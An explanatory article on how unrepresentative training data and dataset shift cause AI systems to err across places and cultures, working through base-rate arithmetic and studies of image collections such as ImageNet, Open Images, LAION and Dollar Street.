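# Unrepresentative training data and the use of AI systems across cultures

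## What a representative dataset is, and how a mismatch becomes error

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from examples, such as photographs, records or texts, instead of following rules a programmer writes. These examples are the system's training data, and a program adjusts itself until its outputs fit them. The people, places or cases the system will be used on are its target population. The training data often differ from the target population because developers collect examples where it is easy to do so, then offer the system wherever there is demand.

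Systems of this kind label photographs, compare faces, answer questions about customs, and search images and video for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Some are predictive risk models, which score people by the estimated chance of a future event, such as a child's removal from home. In all of these systems, the choice of training examples largely determines who bears the errors, mostly for arithmetic reasons.

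### Learning from examples, and what an average hides

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. To train one, a developer needs labelled examples, pairs (x, y) in which x is an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and y is the right answer, such as "dog". The program contains many adjustable numbers. It guesses an answer for each example, a formula called the loss measures how bad the guess is, and the training procedure nudges the numbers in whatever direction lowers the loss. Then it does this again, many times over. As the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* sets out, the quantity that training pushes down is the average loss over the examples:

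(loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example n) / n

The developer hopes this is close to the average loss over the whole population, which nobody can compute because nobody has data from the whole population.

The overall error rate weights each group's error by its share of the examples. If group A supplies 95 of every 100 examples and group B supplies the other five, the overall error is 0.95 times A's error plus 0.05 times B's. Cutting B's error by ten percentage points therefore lowers the overall error by half a point. Cutting A's error by slightly more than half a point has the same effect and is often easier.

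Now take a finished classifier that is right for 95% of cases in region A and 60% in region B. A test set with 95% of its cases from A reports

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60% = 93.25%.

Put the same classifier to work where 90% of cases come from B, and its accuracy is

0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 60% = 63.5%.

The classifier and its accuracy within each region are the same, but the new users have a different mix of cases from the one used to calculate the published figure of 93.25%.

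Measuring accuracy separately for each group or place (subgroup accuracy) would have exposed the problem before anyone moved the system. This takes more test cases than one might think. If 5% of a 1,000-case test set comes from B, that is only 50 cases, and with so few, a true accuracy of 60% can easily be measured as anything from 46% to 74%.

### What "representative" can mean

People usually expect a dataset to be representative. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the formal idea to 1895, when the statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that one could survey part of a population instead of all of it. Some colleagues thought this dangerous, and one objected that "one cannot replace by calculation the real observation of facts". Kiaer answered that a well-planned sample gives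 an "approximate miniature" of the population, like a small barrel with the same contents as a large one.

Chasalow and Levy point out that no sample can be a perfect miniature of a population, because it would have to match the population on every variable and every combination of variables. Two sexes, three age bands and nine racial categories already make 54 cells, and a sample of ordinary size leaves some of them nearly empty. Somebody therefore has to decide which variables count, and that decision can go badly wrong. Chasalow and Levy give the example of *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, by Robert and Helen Lynd. The Lynds wanted a city "as representative as possible" of American life, but also one with few Black or foreign-born residents, and they left Black pupils' answers out of a table of schoolchildren's opinions. Newspapers then presented the book as a portrait of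 the country.

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman used "representative" to describe a method of sampling, which need not select people in proportion to their share of the population. Surveyors can give some people a much higher chance of selection than others, as long as they know those chances and correct for them when computing the result. For example, a national survey can include ten times as many islanders as a proportionate sample would and still produce the right national average.

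Machine learning inherited several meanings of "representative". Suppose that 90% of a country's people live in the lowlands, 9% in the hills and 1% on islands, and that a developer can collect only 300 examples. A miniature of the population would have 270 lowlanders, 27 hill people and three islanders. A dataset that gave each group an equal share would have 100 of each. A dataset with good coverage would have enough examples of every kind of case that matters to the task, in whatever proportions, including different cases within a group, such as islanders indoors and outdoors. The miniature would be excellent for estimating the country's average income but nearly useless for learning what islanders look like.

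Writers in the field switch between these senses, often without saying so. Chasalow and Levy observe that "representation bias" can mean that a sample is out of proportion to the population, or that it is in perfect proportion but includes too few examples of a small group to learn from, so correcting one problem causes the other. The related word "diversity" is also ambiguous. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) cites a taxonomy that defines it in five ways, based on the content of the data, the place of collection, the type of image or text, the demographics, and the background of the people who label the examples.

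Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, counted the ways 140 papers used the idea of representativeness. The papers all introduced new datasets at two leading conferences in 2021. Coverage was the most common substantive sense, appearing in 61% of the papers at one conference and 84% at the other. The miniature sense appeared in 14% and 31%, respectively. In 9% and 6%, the authors asserted that their data were representative without giving grounds.

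Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared the effects of training on a miniature and on a coverage sample, using census records of 195,665 working Californians. They fitted a simple linear model that predicts income from nine facts, including age, schooling and hours worked. One version was trained on a miniature of the records. The other was trained on a coverage sample of the same size, for which people unlike their neighbours in the data were more likely to be selected. On Californians, the miniature version did better, with a mean squared error of 0.79 against 0.83 (lower is better). When both versions were applied to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage version did better in 41 of them. It also narrowed the gap in its predictions between White Californians and Native Americans, who make up 0.9% of the California records.

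The differences are modest, and a linear model of income is very different from an image classifier. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also warn that sampling unusual cases helps a minority only if its members look unusual in the recorded variables. Still, the direction of the result makes sense, because a sample that is a miniature of one population fits that population closely, and some of that fit is no use for other populations. A useful definition of "representative dataset" must therefore name a population and a purpose. A representative dataset matches its target population in the respects that matter for the task.

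### Three ways in which a new place can differ

P(x) is how common an input is, P(y) is how common an answer is, and P(y | x) is the chance that answer y is right given input x. A classifier is trained to estimate P(y | x). Statisticians call any difference in these quantities between training and use a dataset shift, and they sort shifts by which quantities stay the same.

In a covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. The inputs look different, but the right answer for any given input does not change. The textbook chapter gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the classifier's training data included no cartoons. Wedding photographs from Hyderabad pose the same difficulty for a classifier trained mostly on Western ones.

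In a base-rate shift, also called label shift or prior probability shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y), the distribution of inputs that go with each answer, stays the same. For example, influenza makes people cough in July much as it does in January, but far fewer people have it in July, so a July cough is weaker evidence of influenza.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x) itself, because the meaning, the law or the custom differs. The textbook chapter's example is the American soft drink, which goes by different names in different parts of the country, so the correct label for the same drink depends on the region. *Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) reports that crossed fingers wish someone luck in the United States but can offend in Vietnam, particularly when the audience is female. A classifier that recognizes the gesture perfectly will still misinterpret it in Vietnam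 if its labels came from Americans.

(There is an overlap here that can confuse. A base-rate shift also alters P(y | x), since a cough means something different in July. But it does so in a way that one can calculate, whereas in a concept shift, as *Shift Happens* (2021) puts it, the relationship has changed in an unknown way.)

Data can be unrepresentative because it comes from a different time, as well as from a different place. Chasalow and Levy recount how American life insurers in the 1880s, not long after the end of slavery, used mortality figures to sell Black applicants two-thirds of the standard benefit at the full price, and argued that the difference in death rates was permanent. Opponents replied that figures from that past could not represent the future. They also argued that Black applicants had a right to equal treatment whatever the figures showed, an objection that better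 data cannot resolve.

It is hard to tell from the inputs alone which shift has happened. If a clinic in a new town sees more coughing patients than the program's training data would predict, perhaps more people there have influenza. That is a base-rate shift, and a given cough is more likely to mean influenza. Perhaps instead the air is bad, which is closer to a covariate shift, and a given cough is no more likely to mean influenza than before. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, the data alone cannot show which of the two has occurred. Concept shift can be impossible to detect without fresh labels. In the textbook chapter's extreme case, the pictures stay exactly the same but every "cat" is now a "dog".

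The type of mismatch to expect depends partly on the kind of data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), covariate shift is prevalent in images, since people mostly agree on what a picture shows. In tables of records, such as those behind a risk score, changes in P(y | x) are prevalent because the table lacks variables that influence the outcome and differ from place to place. For example, two families with identical entries in a database may live near very different schools, clinics and relatives.

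### The same score at two base rates

Base-rate shift is hard to judge by intuition, so a numerical example helps. Suppose a risk score catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the families in which nothing is wrong (its false positive rate). An agency applies it to 1,000 families in each of two places.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Families with a true case | 100 | 20 |
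| Families without one | 900 | 980 |
| Correct flags (80% of true cases) | 80 | 16 |
| Wrong flags (10% of the rest) | 90 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80 / 170 = 47% | 16 / 114 = 14% |

In the first location, nearly half of caseworkers' visits to flagged families find a true case. In the second, about six in seven of these visits are to families that have done nothing wrong. The score performs as well in the second location as in the first on both measures that its makers would normally report.

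This is the easiest of the shifts to correct. *Shift Happens* describes the standard correction, which follows from Bayes' theorem and requires only the new base rate. In the first place, the odds that a flagged family is a true case are 80 to 90. The odds before any flag are 1 to 9 in the first place and 1 to 49 in the second, so one multiplies 80/90 by 9/49. This gives odds of about 0.16, or a probability of 14%, as in the table. If the new base rate is unknown, the textbook chapter gives a way to estimate it from the flags. The share of families flagged must equal 0.8 times the base rate plus 0.1 times the share of families that are not true cases. In the second place, 11.4% of families are flagged, which implies a base rate of 2%. Both methods assume that true cases look alike in both places, which the agency would have to check.

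The correction makes the number attached to a flag accurate, but the 98 families are still flagged. If the agency raises the threshold, it will flag fewer families but also miss more of the 20 true cases. No threshold solves the problem completely. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, cite a mathematical result that a score cannot both mean the same thing in every group and make errors at the same rates in every group unless it is perfect or the base rates are equal.

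Base rates also make studies harder to interpret. In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) trained five image classifiers to recognise malignant skin lesions, using a standard collection of 10,015 images from Austria and Australia. They estimate that about 5% of the images show darker skin, roughly in line with the source population, so the collection is representative in that respect. They then tested the classifiers on 165 images from Bogotá, Colombia. When one of the five classified a lesion as malignant, it was right 90% of the time on lighter skin and 48% of the time on darker skin. They conclude that proportional data do not guarantee equal performance. They propose judging a dataset by the results it produces, by subtracting overall performance from performance in each subgroup and comparing the difference with a tolerance fixed in advance.

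The proposal is sound, but the share of alarms that were correct, 90% for lighter skin and 48% for darker skin, is a poor measure of the disparity. The published rates imply that 79 of the 107 lighter-skin images were malignant, but only 19 of the 58 darker-skin images. If the darker-skin group had the same base rate as the lighter-skin group, and the classifier's two error rates stayed the same, the 48% would rise to about 84%, so most of the gap comes from the difference in base rates. A low share of correct alarms also means that many alarms are false, not that the classifier overlooks cancers in darker skin, as the paper claims. The classifier missed 4 of 19 cancers in darker skin and 9 of 79 in lighter skin. It raised false alarms on 16 of 39 harmless lesions in darker skin and 8 of 28 in lighter skin. Both error rates were higher for darker skin, as Morales-Forero and colleagues suspected,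 but with so few images neither difference is statistically significant.

### Missing cases and substitute answers

Training data can have two further faults even before a system is used in a new place. The first is a coverage gap, where a kind of case found in the target population is missing, or almost missing, from the examples. The textbook chapter describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but struggled to recruit healthy older men, so it used university students as the healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormones, diet or drinking habits without detecting the disease. The data lacked healthy older men, whom the test would need to identify as free of the disease.

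The data used across a whole field can have the same gaps. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a count of the American patient groups used in clinical machine-learning studies, in which 71% of the studies used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states contributed none.

The second fault concerns the answers. A proxy label is a recorded outcome that stands in for the thing one wants to predict. Nobody has a complete list of abused children, so the developer of a risk model may use removals from home. Training then gives a good estimate of the chance of removal, which can differ from the chance of abuse. Suppose 5% of children in each of two districts suffer abuse, and neither district ever removes a child wrongly. One district removes 60% of the abused children and the other 20%. The recorded rates are then 3% and 1%, and a model trained on both districts' records will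 rate children in the second as having one-third the risk. Using the model in a new place also introduces concept shift, because removals depend on local law, budgets and habits, even where parents behave the same.

### What more data can cure

People often respond to these problems by collecting more data. Whether that helps depends on what is wrong with the existing data and where the new data come from.

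Chen and colleagues split the error in each group into three parts. Variance is the part that comes from having too few examples, so that a different draw would have produced a noticeably different model. Bias, in their technical sense, comes from a type of model too rigid to fit the group. Noise is what remains for even the best possible model, because the recorded variables do not determine the outcome. More examples of the group shrink the variance. They do nothing about noise, which only new variables can reduce. In their experiments the error of a group follows a curve of the form

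error = α × n^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of examples from that group and δ is a floor. Say the floor is 20%, β is one half, and 100 examples give an error of 30%. Then 400 examples give 25%, and 10,000 give 21%. After that, a developer who wants to do better has to measure something new about each person. Chen and colleagues explicitly set faulty labels aside, and for a proxy label the outlook is worse: with more examples the model becomes more exact about removals and comes no closer to abuse.

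For a system that has already moved, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to find out which remedy to pay for. Their example is a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. It learned from West Virginia, where it was right 70% of the time; in Maryland it was right 61% of the time. To divide up the loss, they train a second classifier to guess which of the two states a record comes from. People whom it cannot place with confidence are common to both states, and this shared group makes a like-for-like comparison possible. The loss then falls into three parts:

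- The model may do worse on the shared group than on West Virginians generally, even by West Virginia's own outcomes. Maryland then simply has more of the people who were always hard to predict. The old data can still serve, with reweighting so that these people count for more.
- Within the shared group, the model may do worse in Maryland than in West Virginia. The same kind of person has a different chance of a job there. More records from West Virginia are no use. The developer needs outcomes from Maryland, or new variables that explain the difference.
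- The model may do worse on Marylanders generally than on the shared group. Here the trouble is people whom West Virginia hardly has, which is a coverage gap, and the remedy is to go and collect data on those people.

Cai and colleagues caution that the line between the first and third parts is somewhat arbitrary. The line between the second part and the other two matters more, because it separates a change in the answers from a shortage of examples.

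Reweighting can't fill a true gap, because there are no examples to weight. The startup with the blood test would not have solved its problem by adding ten thousand students to its collection. According to the textbook chapter, there is little alternative to new labels for concept shift, and in drastic cases to training from scratch. If the change is small or gradual, it may be enough to fine-tune the model, that is, to train an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The labels in that set still have to come from people who know the new place.

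Collecting data can also harm the people it describes. Chasalow and Levy warn that pursuing representative data can lead to surveillance, particularly of those least able to resist it, and that some groups would rather stay out of a dataset. They mention a 2019 workshop titled "Please Don't Include Us".

### Country as a stand-in for culture

To find a coverage gap or a concept shift between cultures, a researcher first has to decide which people belong to which culture, and there is no agreed way to do that. "Culture" may refer to a country, a language, a level of income, a set of customs or a body of law. These affect a classifier in different ways. Income affects which objects people have in their kitchens, so it mainly changes the inputs. Custom does this too, but it can also change what a gesture means. Law can change the right answer, since the same act may be an offence in one place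 but legal in another.

In practice, researchers represent culture with something they can easily look up, such as a language or a country. Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026), in *CultureMINE*, reviewed more than 375 papers on culture and language technology and recorded the stand-in for culture that each one used. They found that the makers of cultural datasets rely more on coarse stand-ins than on established frameworks from social science, which may be more convenient but less precise. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025), a study of how one language model judges social norms, uses country, which it describes as the most common stand-in in the field despite its limitations. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026), a review of more than 50 papers, does not treat any of the usual measures as a full account of culture.

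Grouping people by country is convenient because people know which country they live in and most databases record it. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) points out that this hides ethnic, linguistic and religious differences within borders, as well as communities that live far outside them. It finds one test that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and another that treats Arabic as equivalent to "Middle Eastern culture". *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025), which catalogues the limitations that researchers admit to in their own papers, adds that culture changes over time and that a person's values may differ from those of the culture a dataset assigns them to. As with regions A and B, an accuracy figure for "India" or "Brazil" is an average over very different households, and it can hide a subgroup for which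 the system works badly, just as a worldwide figure can.

Even a carefully built dataset can represent some cultures only approximately. Yerukola and colleagues asked 268 people to judge how offensive 25 gestures are, using 288 pairings of a gesture with a country, and they acknowledge that country is a limited stand-in for culture. The pairings cover 85 countries, but the annotators came from only 51, because recruiting in all 85 was impractical and the researchers grouped countries by United Nations subregion. For at least 34 countries, the judgments therefore came from people in other countries in the same subregion. Offensiveness can also vary within a country, and the researchers note that crossed fingers are offensive in parts of Vietnam.

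## Wedding photographs in image collections built from the Western web

In the 2010s, developers who wanted a program to recognise things in photographs often started from one of two free collections, ImageNet or Open Images. ImageNet, released in 2009, groups photographs under nouns from WordNet, an English lexical database. Its widely used 2012 release has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, with one label per image. Open Images, released in 2016, lists about nine million photographs, each of which can have several labels from a set of about 6,000. Researchers used both collections mainly as benchmarks for comparing programs, but developers who could not afford to gather their own photographs also used them for practical work.

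In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues at Google looked at what this meant for developing countries. They estimated where the photographs in each collection came from, then took classifiers trained on the two collections and tested them on pictures from other places, including some of Indian bridegrooms.

### Locating the photographs

Neither Open Images nor ImageNet came with a reliable record of where each photograph was taken, so Shankar and colleagues relied on indirect evidence, such as accompanying text and metadata linked to the image's web address. They could assign a country to about two million of the nine million photographs in Open Images, and to a smaller share of the 14 million images in the full 2011 release of ImageNet.

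| Share of located photographs | ImageNet | Open Images |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 45% | more than 32% |
| India | 2.1% | 2% |
| China | 1% | 1% |

Six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60% of the photographs in Open Images whose location was known, though India and China each had more than a sixth of the world's people at the time. Shankar and colleagues had expected some skew, but wrote that the extent of it surprised them.

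The researchers acknowledge that the photographs they could locate may differ from the rest. If Americans leave more clues to their location than other people do, the estimated American share is too high. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) used a different check, looking up the locations of images from the photo-sharing site Flickr through Flickr itself. Their maps of ImageNet, Open Images and COCO show the same thin coverage of Africa, India, China and South-East Asia.

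The 2012 release of ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per category. If 2.1% of its bridegrooms are Indian, the category has at most 27 photographs to cover every region, religion and style of dress in India.

### The test with pictures from Hyderabad

To collect new pictures, Shankar and colleagues asked crowd workers in Hyderabad to find web images that matched particular labels and came from a community the workers identified with. A spot check of the pictures for one label, "groom, bridegroom", found that they appeared to show traditions commonly associated with India. Labels such as "infielder", a baseball position, and "Captain America" were harder to match because the workers' communities had no obvious examples of them.

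The researchers then ran two publicly available classifiers of the same design on the pictures, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Open Images. They reported the results as log-likelihoods instead of counting right and wrong answers. The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label. A probability of 1 becomes 0, 0.5 becomes about −0.7, and 0.0001 becomes about −9.2. The plots are smoothed histograms of these values. A hump near zero, at the right-hand end, means the classifier recognised most of the pictures with confidence, while a curve that stretches far to the left means it gave many of them almost no chance of being bridegrooms.

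With both classifiers, the Hyderabad bridegrooms scored far lower than the bridegrooms in the collections' own test sets. The classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled them "chain mail", and sometimes "cloth", "academic gown" or "vestment". When the researchers mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the label, the map highlighted the face, not the embroidered clothes, in every case they examined. They found this surprising and did not explain it, so the cause of the errors remains unclear.

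The researchers also collected pictures from 15 countries from a large store of web images, estimating the country as before and using an automatic labeller to identify the subject. The classifier recognised most bridegrooms from the United States and Australia with high confidence, while its confidence for those from Ethiopia and Pakistan ranged from low to high. For some other categories, its confidence was about the same in every country.

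The study reports neither the number of Hyderabad pictures nor an error rate, and a smoothed histogram looks much the same for 50 pictures as for 50,000. It also compares the Hyderabad pictures with test images gathered in the same way as the training images. Pictures found on the web by workers in Ohio might also have scored lower than those test images, but the study had no such comparison group. The 15-country comparison is better in this respect because the researchers used one procedure for every country and still found a gap.

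That procedure relies on an automatic labeller, which may itself have made mistakes. If it overlooked the bridegrooms who look least like Western ones, only the easier cases were left and the true gap is wider. If it mistook some Ethiopian wedding guests for bridegrooms, some of the low scores were correct and the true gap is narrower. The researchers point out that web image search also uses classifiers, so the Hyderabad workers depended on similar technology.

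The wording of the labels also affects the result. ImageNet allows one answer per picture, so "cloth" counts as an error for a man in heavy brocade, even though much of the picture is cloth. The direction of the result is convincing, but its size is unknown. Both classifiers are long out of date, and a current system might well label the same pictures correctly.

### How the skew arises

The makers of both collections tried to make them diverse, and nobody set out to exclude Indian weddings. The skew built up over several steps, each reasonable by itself.

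ImageNet's makers collected images by sending each category's WordNet synonyms to several image search engines, as *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes. To get more varied results, they also translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The list of categories was still English, though, and DeVries and colleagues point out that a list of English nouns leaves out clothes, household items and cultural events that have no English name. Even an exact translation can bring up different pictures. When DeVries and colleagues searched Flickr for the same nouns in English and in Hindi, the results looked clearly different. They mention weddings as something that looks very different in India and America.

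Search words can't fully explain the skew, though, because Google gathered Open Images without any. According to *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), Google took every Flickr photograph that had a particular free licence in November 2015, then removed offensive images, near-duplicates and images that also appeared elsewhere on the web. It avoided search words so as not to build in its own idea of what the collection should contain. Yet about a third of the photographs that Shankar and colleagues could trace to a country were American, which suggests that much of the skew was already on Flickr.

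Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023), in *Flickr Africa*, studied who puts photographs there. They searched Flickr for the name of each of 54 African countries and of four European countries with populations similar to some of them. Switzerland and Sierra Leone have about the same number of people, but the search for Switzerland returned 129,518 photographs with map coordinates and the search for Sierra Leone returned 7,303. Visitors also took most of the African pictures. For every photograph of Sierra Leone by a local, there were 4.3 by foreigners, against 1.4 in Switzerland. (These figures rely on the home location that photographers give in their profiles, so an emigrant who flies home for a cousin's wedding counts as a foreigner.)

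In a sample of the African photographs, about 78% were taken outdoors and 90% in public places. The European figures were almost the same, but Europe has far more photographs. A ceremony in a family's courtyard in Freetown is unlikely to be among the few thousand pictures of Sierra Leone. Licensing reduces the number further, because Open Images left out pictures under "All Rights Reserved", which is Flickr's default and covered about 80% of the pictures that Naggita and colleagues found.

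Paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk then labelled the candidate images for ImageNet. They saw a set of images with a definition and a link to Wikipedia, and voted on whether each image matched. An image entered the collection only if a convincing majority said yes. The makers checked the result and found that 99.7% of the labels were correct. That figure covers only accepted images, so it leaves out any that were wrongly rejected, such as a photograph of a bridegroom whom most voters did not recognise as one.

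Classifiers suggested the labels for Open Images, and people then checked them. In the fourth version, people checked a label for the test set only if an existing Google classifier had given it a confidence above 0.5. If that classifier missed a wedding in a photograph, nobody checked for one. The test set therefore probably lacks the cases on which such classifiers fail. For the training set, people also checked some low-scoring suggestions, which should have recovered part of what the classifiers missed.

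Labellers from different places can also disagree about what a word covers. When labellers for Open Images drew a box around each "human hand", people in some parts of the world included the whole arm. The project solved this by showing everyone a correct example before the work began. This made the boxes consistent, but it also treated one meaning of "hand" as correct for everyone.

If nearly all the pictures labeled "wedding" show white dresses and dark suits, a classifier trained on them will learn to associate weddings with those clothes, even if nobody intended it. Google Research's *Introducing the Inclusive Images Competition* illustrated this with four wedding photographs donated by employees. A classifier trained on Open Images did not properly apply wedding labels to photographs of traditions from different parts of the world. According to VentureBeat's *Google's Inclusive Images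 Competition spurs development of less biased image classification AI* (2018), the classifier did give a photograph of a white bride in a long Western-style dress a wedding label, along with labels such as "dress" and "women". *The Inclusive Images Competition* (Sculley, Ivanov and colleagues, 2019) describes the contest, which invited teams to build classifiers that would work better on images from unfamiliar places.

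### Collections made from captioned web images

Many newer systems learn from pictures paired with captions. CLIP, for example, scores how well a text matches an image, and Stable Diffusion generates an image from a text. Programs build the training collections by going through web pages and saving each picture with its accompanying text. One such collection, LAION-400M, has about 400 million pairs. This method needs no list of categories or paid labellers, but what it collects still depends on who puts pictures on the web and in what language they describe them.

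In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) audited three such collections: Re-LAION (a safer re-release of a larger LAION collection), DataComp1B and Conceptual Captions. For each of 20 common subjects, such as houses, roads, kitchens and wedding dresses, they took up to a million English captions from each collection. A language model picked out any place name in the caption. A program then looked up similar names in a geographical database, and the language model used these to choose a country. This helps with names like Cambridge, which could be in England or Massachusetts. On 5,000 captions that the researchers labelled by hand, 91% of the countries this method assigned were correct, and it found 93% of those it should have found. Finally, a separate classifier discarded pictures that did not show the subject.

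Among the captions that named a place, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada together accounted for 48.0%, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. The number of pictures from a country correlated with the size of its economy (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation) but only weakly with its population. The three collections had 12 of their 15 most frequent countries in common, so a developer who switched from one to another would get a similar mix of countries.

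The geographic mix changes with the language of the captions. Basu and colleagues translated Spanish, Hindi, Greek and Japanese captions from Re-LAION into English and repeated the analysis. South America's share was 26.4% in the Spanish captions, and Asia's was 92.6% in the Hindi captions and 70.4% in the Japanese ones. Each set is lopsided in its own way, but together they show that the web has many pictures from places that are scarce in the English captions, and that filtering out non-English captions removes many of those pictures.

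### How bias passes from data to models

How much skewed training pictures skew a model is hard to measure without knowing what is in the pictures. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) set out to label every person in that collection. They used software to find the people, then trained classifiers to record each person's apparent gender and apparent race or ethnicity, which gave them labels for about 200 million figures. About 42% of these were labelled as men and 35% as women. About 28% were labelled as white, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people, while more than half had no clear racial or ethnic label. The racial labels are partly a matter of opinion. In a check on 648 images, human judges agreed with each other only moderately often, and the classifier agreed with them almost as often.

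The captions are skewed too. Girrbach and colleagues searched for captions containing any of 63 words related to crime. People who appeared Middle Eastern were about three times as common in the pictures with these captions as in the whole collection, and people who appeared Black were about one and a half times as common.

To measure how bias passes from data into models, researchers took more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor". For each word, they found the pictures with that word in the caption and calculated what share showed women, leaving out pictures that showed both sexes. They then tested whether CLIP matched the word more closely to pictures of women or of men, and counted the women in 100 pictures that Stable Diffusion generated for the word. In a linear fit, the gender leaning in the data accounted for roughly 60% to 70% of the variation in the models' leaning.

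The relationship is strong, but it is a correlation. A firmer test would be to alter the data, retrain the model and see whether its bias changed as predicted. The result also concerns gender, and the researchers did not repeat the calculation for countries. They tried it for race and ethnicity, but the outcome was inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with people who were not white, a shortage that might itself cause a bias.

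A model's images can also be less varied than its training data. Basu and colleagues asked a version of Stable Diffusion, trained on LAION captions, for pictures of the same subjects in named countries. The results looked fairly realistic but covered very little of the variety in the real pictures. Its Indian cars tended to be old and battered, while those in the collection's real pictures varied widely. Some of the difference may come from the short prompts the researchers used. But if the model does narrow what it learns, adding more pictures of Indian cars may not be enough to make its output as varied as the real pictures.

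### Are captions good evidence of origin?

Country names in captions may be a poor guide to where pictures came from. Most captions name no place. The share without one was between 55% and 58% in the three English collections, and 86% for wedding dresses in Re-LAION. People may also be more likely to name a place when it is foreign to them or their readers. An American who posts a picture of her own kitchen, for example, has little reason to mention the United States.

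Place names can mislead as well. When Naggita and colleagues searched Flickr for "Chad", only 5% of the photographs with coordinates came from that country, and 55% came from the United States, where Chad is also a man's name. Girrbach and colleagues counted country names in LAION-400M and found China first, France second, the United States third and the United Kingdom eleventh. In the audit by Basu and colleagues, the United States and the United Kingdom came first. One likely reason is that Basu and colleagues also counted towns and regions, which would include a British estate agent's caption that mentions "Rochester" but not "United Kingdom".

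The figure of 48.0% therefore covers only pictures whose captions name a place. If about 57% of captions name no place, the three countries' true share of all pictures could in principle be anywhere from 21% to 78%. But missing place names are unlikely to explain Africa's low share. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, and for its share of these collections to match, about 30% of the pictures without a place name would have to be African, eight times its share among the pictures with one. The studies based on Flickr coordinates, which do not depend on captions, show a similar imbalance. It is reasonable to trust the broad ranking of regions, but not the exact percentages or the order of individual countries.

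Locating pictures by what they show would avoid the problem, but the methods that Basu and colleagues tried were not accurate enough. They tested a program called GeoCLIP on pictures whose captions named a country. Its prediction matched the caption for 60% of the hills, but only 30% of the wedding dresses and 20% of the kitchens. It did worst on indoor scenes and personal belongings, whose captions are also the least likely to name a place.

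Even a complete and accurate record of where pictures were taken would not reliably show whose customs they depict, because country is only a proxy for culture. Among the wedding-dress captions in Re-LAION that name a place, Asia's share is 30.4%, compared with 30.7% for Europe and 28.3% for North America. Some of the captions that name Asian places may well be advertisements for white gowns made in Asia and sold abroad.

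## Household objects in rich and poor homes

Most very poor households are in poor countries, so when a classifier fails on photographs from Burkina Faso, the cause may be the country, the poverty of the homes, or both. A photograph's location alone can't show which. Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday items such as beds, stoves, soap and toothbrushes, allows a better test because it also records each household's income. A team of photographers took the pictures in homes around the world. The income figure is an estimate of monthly consumption per adult, in US dollars adjusted for local prices.

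### The 2019 test

DeVries and colleagues used Dollar Street photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries. They dropped categories that depend on opinion, such as "most loved item", and kept 117. In February 2019 they ran the pictures through five commercial services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, and through a sixth system trained only on public data.

Annotators in the United States looked at each picture, its Dollar Street category and each system's top five labels, and marked the answer correct if any of the five matched. This scoring is lenient, but it allows a fair comparison between systems with different vocabularies, because an annotator can accept "couch" for a sofa.

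All six systems did worse on poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower in homes living on less than $50 a month than in homes living on more than $3,500. The difference between countries was larger, at 15 to 20 percentage points between the United States and Somalia or Burkina Faso. Some categories had much wider gaps than average between the richest and poorest homes, with differences of more than 20 points for beds, kitchens and bathrooms. The researchers worked at Facebook and found a similar pattern across countries in one of the company's own systems.

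### Soap in a Nepali home and a British one

One of the photographs shows soap in a Nepali home with an income of $288 a month. All six systems labelled it as food. Microsoft's labels included "cheese" and "bread", Google's included "spam", and Amazon's included "burger". For soap in a British home with an income of $1,890 a month, IBM's service and the public model gave the label "soap dispenser". The other four mostly named things found near soap, such as "sink", "toilet" and "faucet".

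DeVries and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences in how objects look and the settings they appear in, and this pair of pictures seems to show both. Judging by the answers, the soap is probably a solid block in Nepal and a bottle with a pump in Britain. The setting matters because a sink is a strong hint that the object beside it is soap, and a home without a bathroom lacks that hint. Both differences are covariate shifts, since "soap" is still the right answer.

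The setting seems to matter a lot, since four of the six systems described the British bathroom without naming the soap. But the two pictures differ in both the soap and the setting, so they can't show how much each one matters. Testing that would require photographing the Nepali soap beside the British sink and the British bottle in the Nepali home. DeVries and colleagues drew their conclusion from looking at examples.

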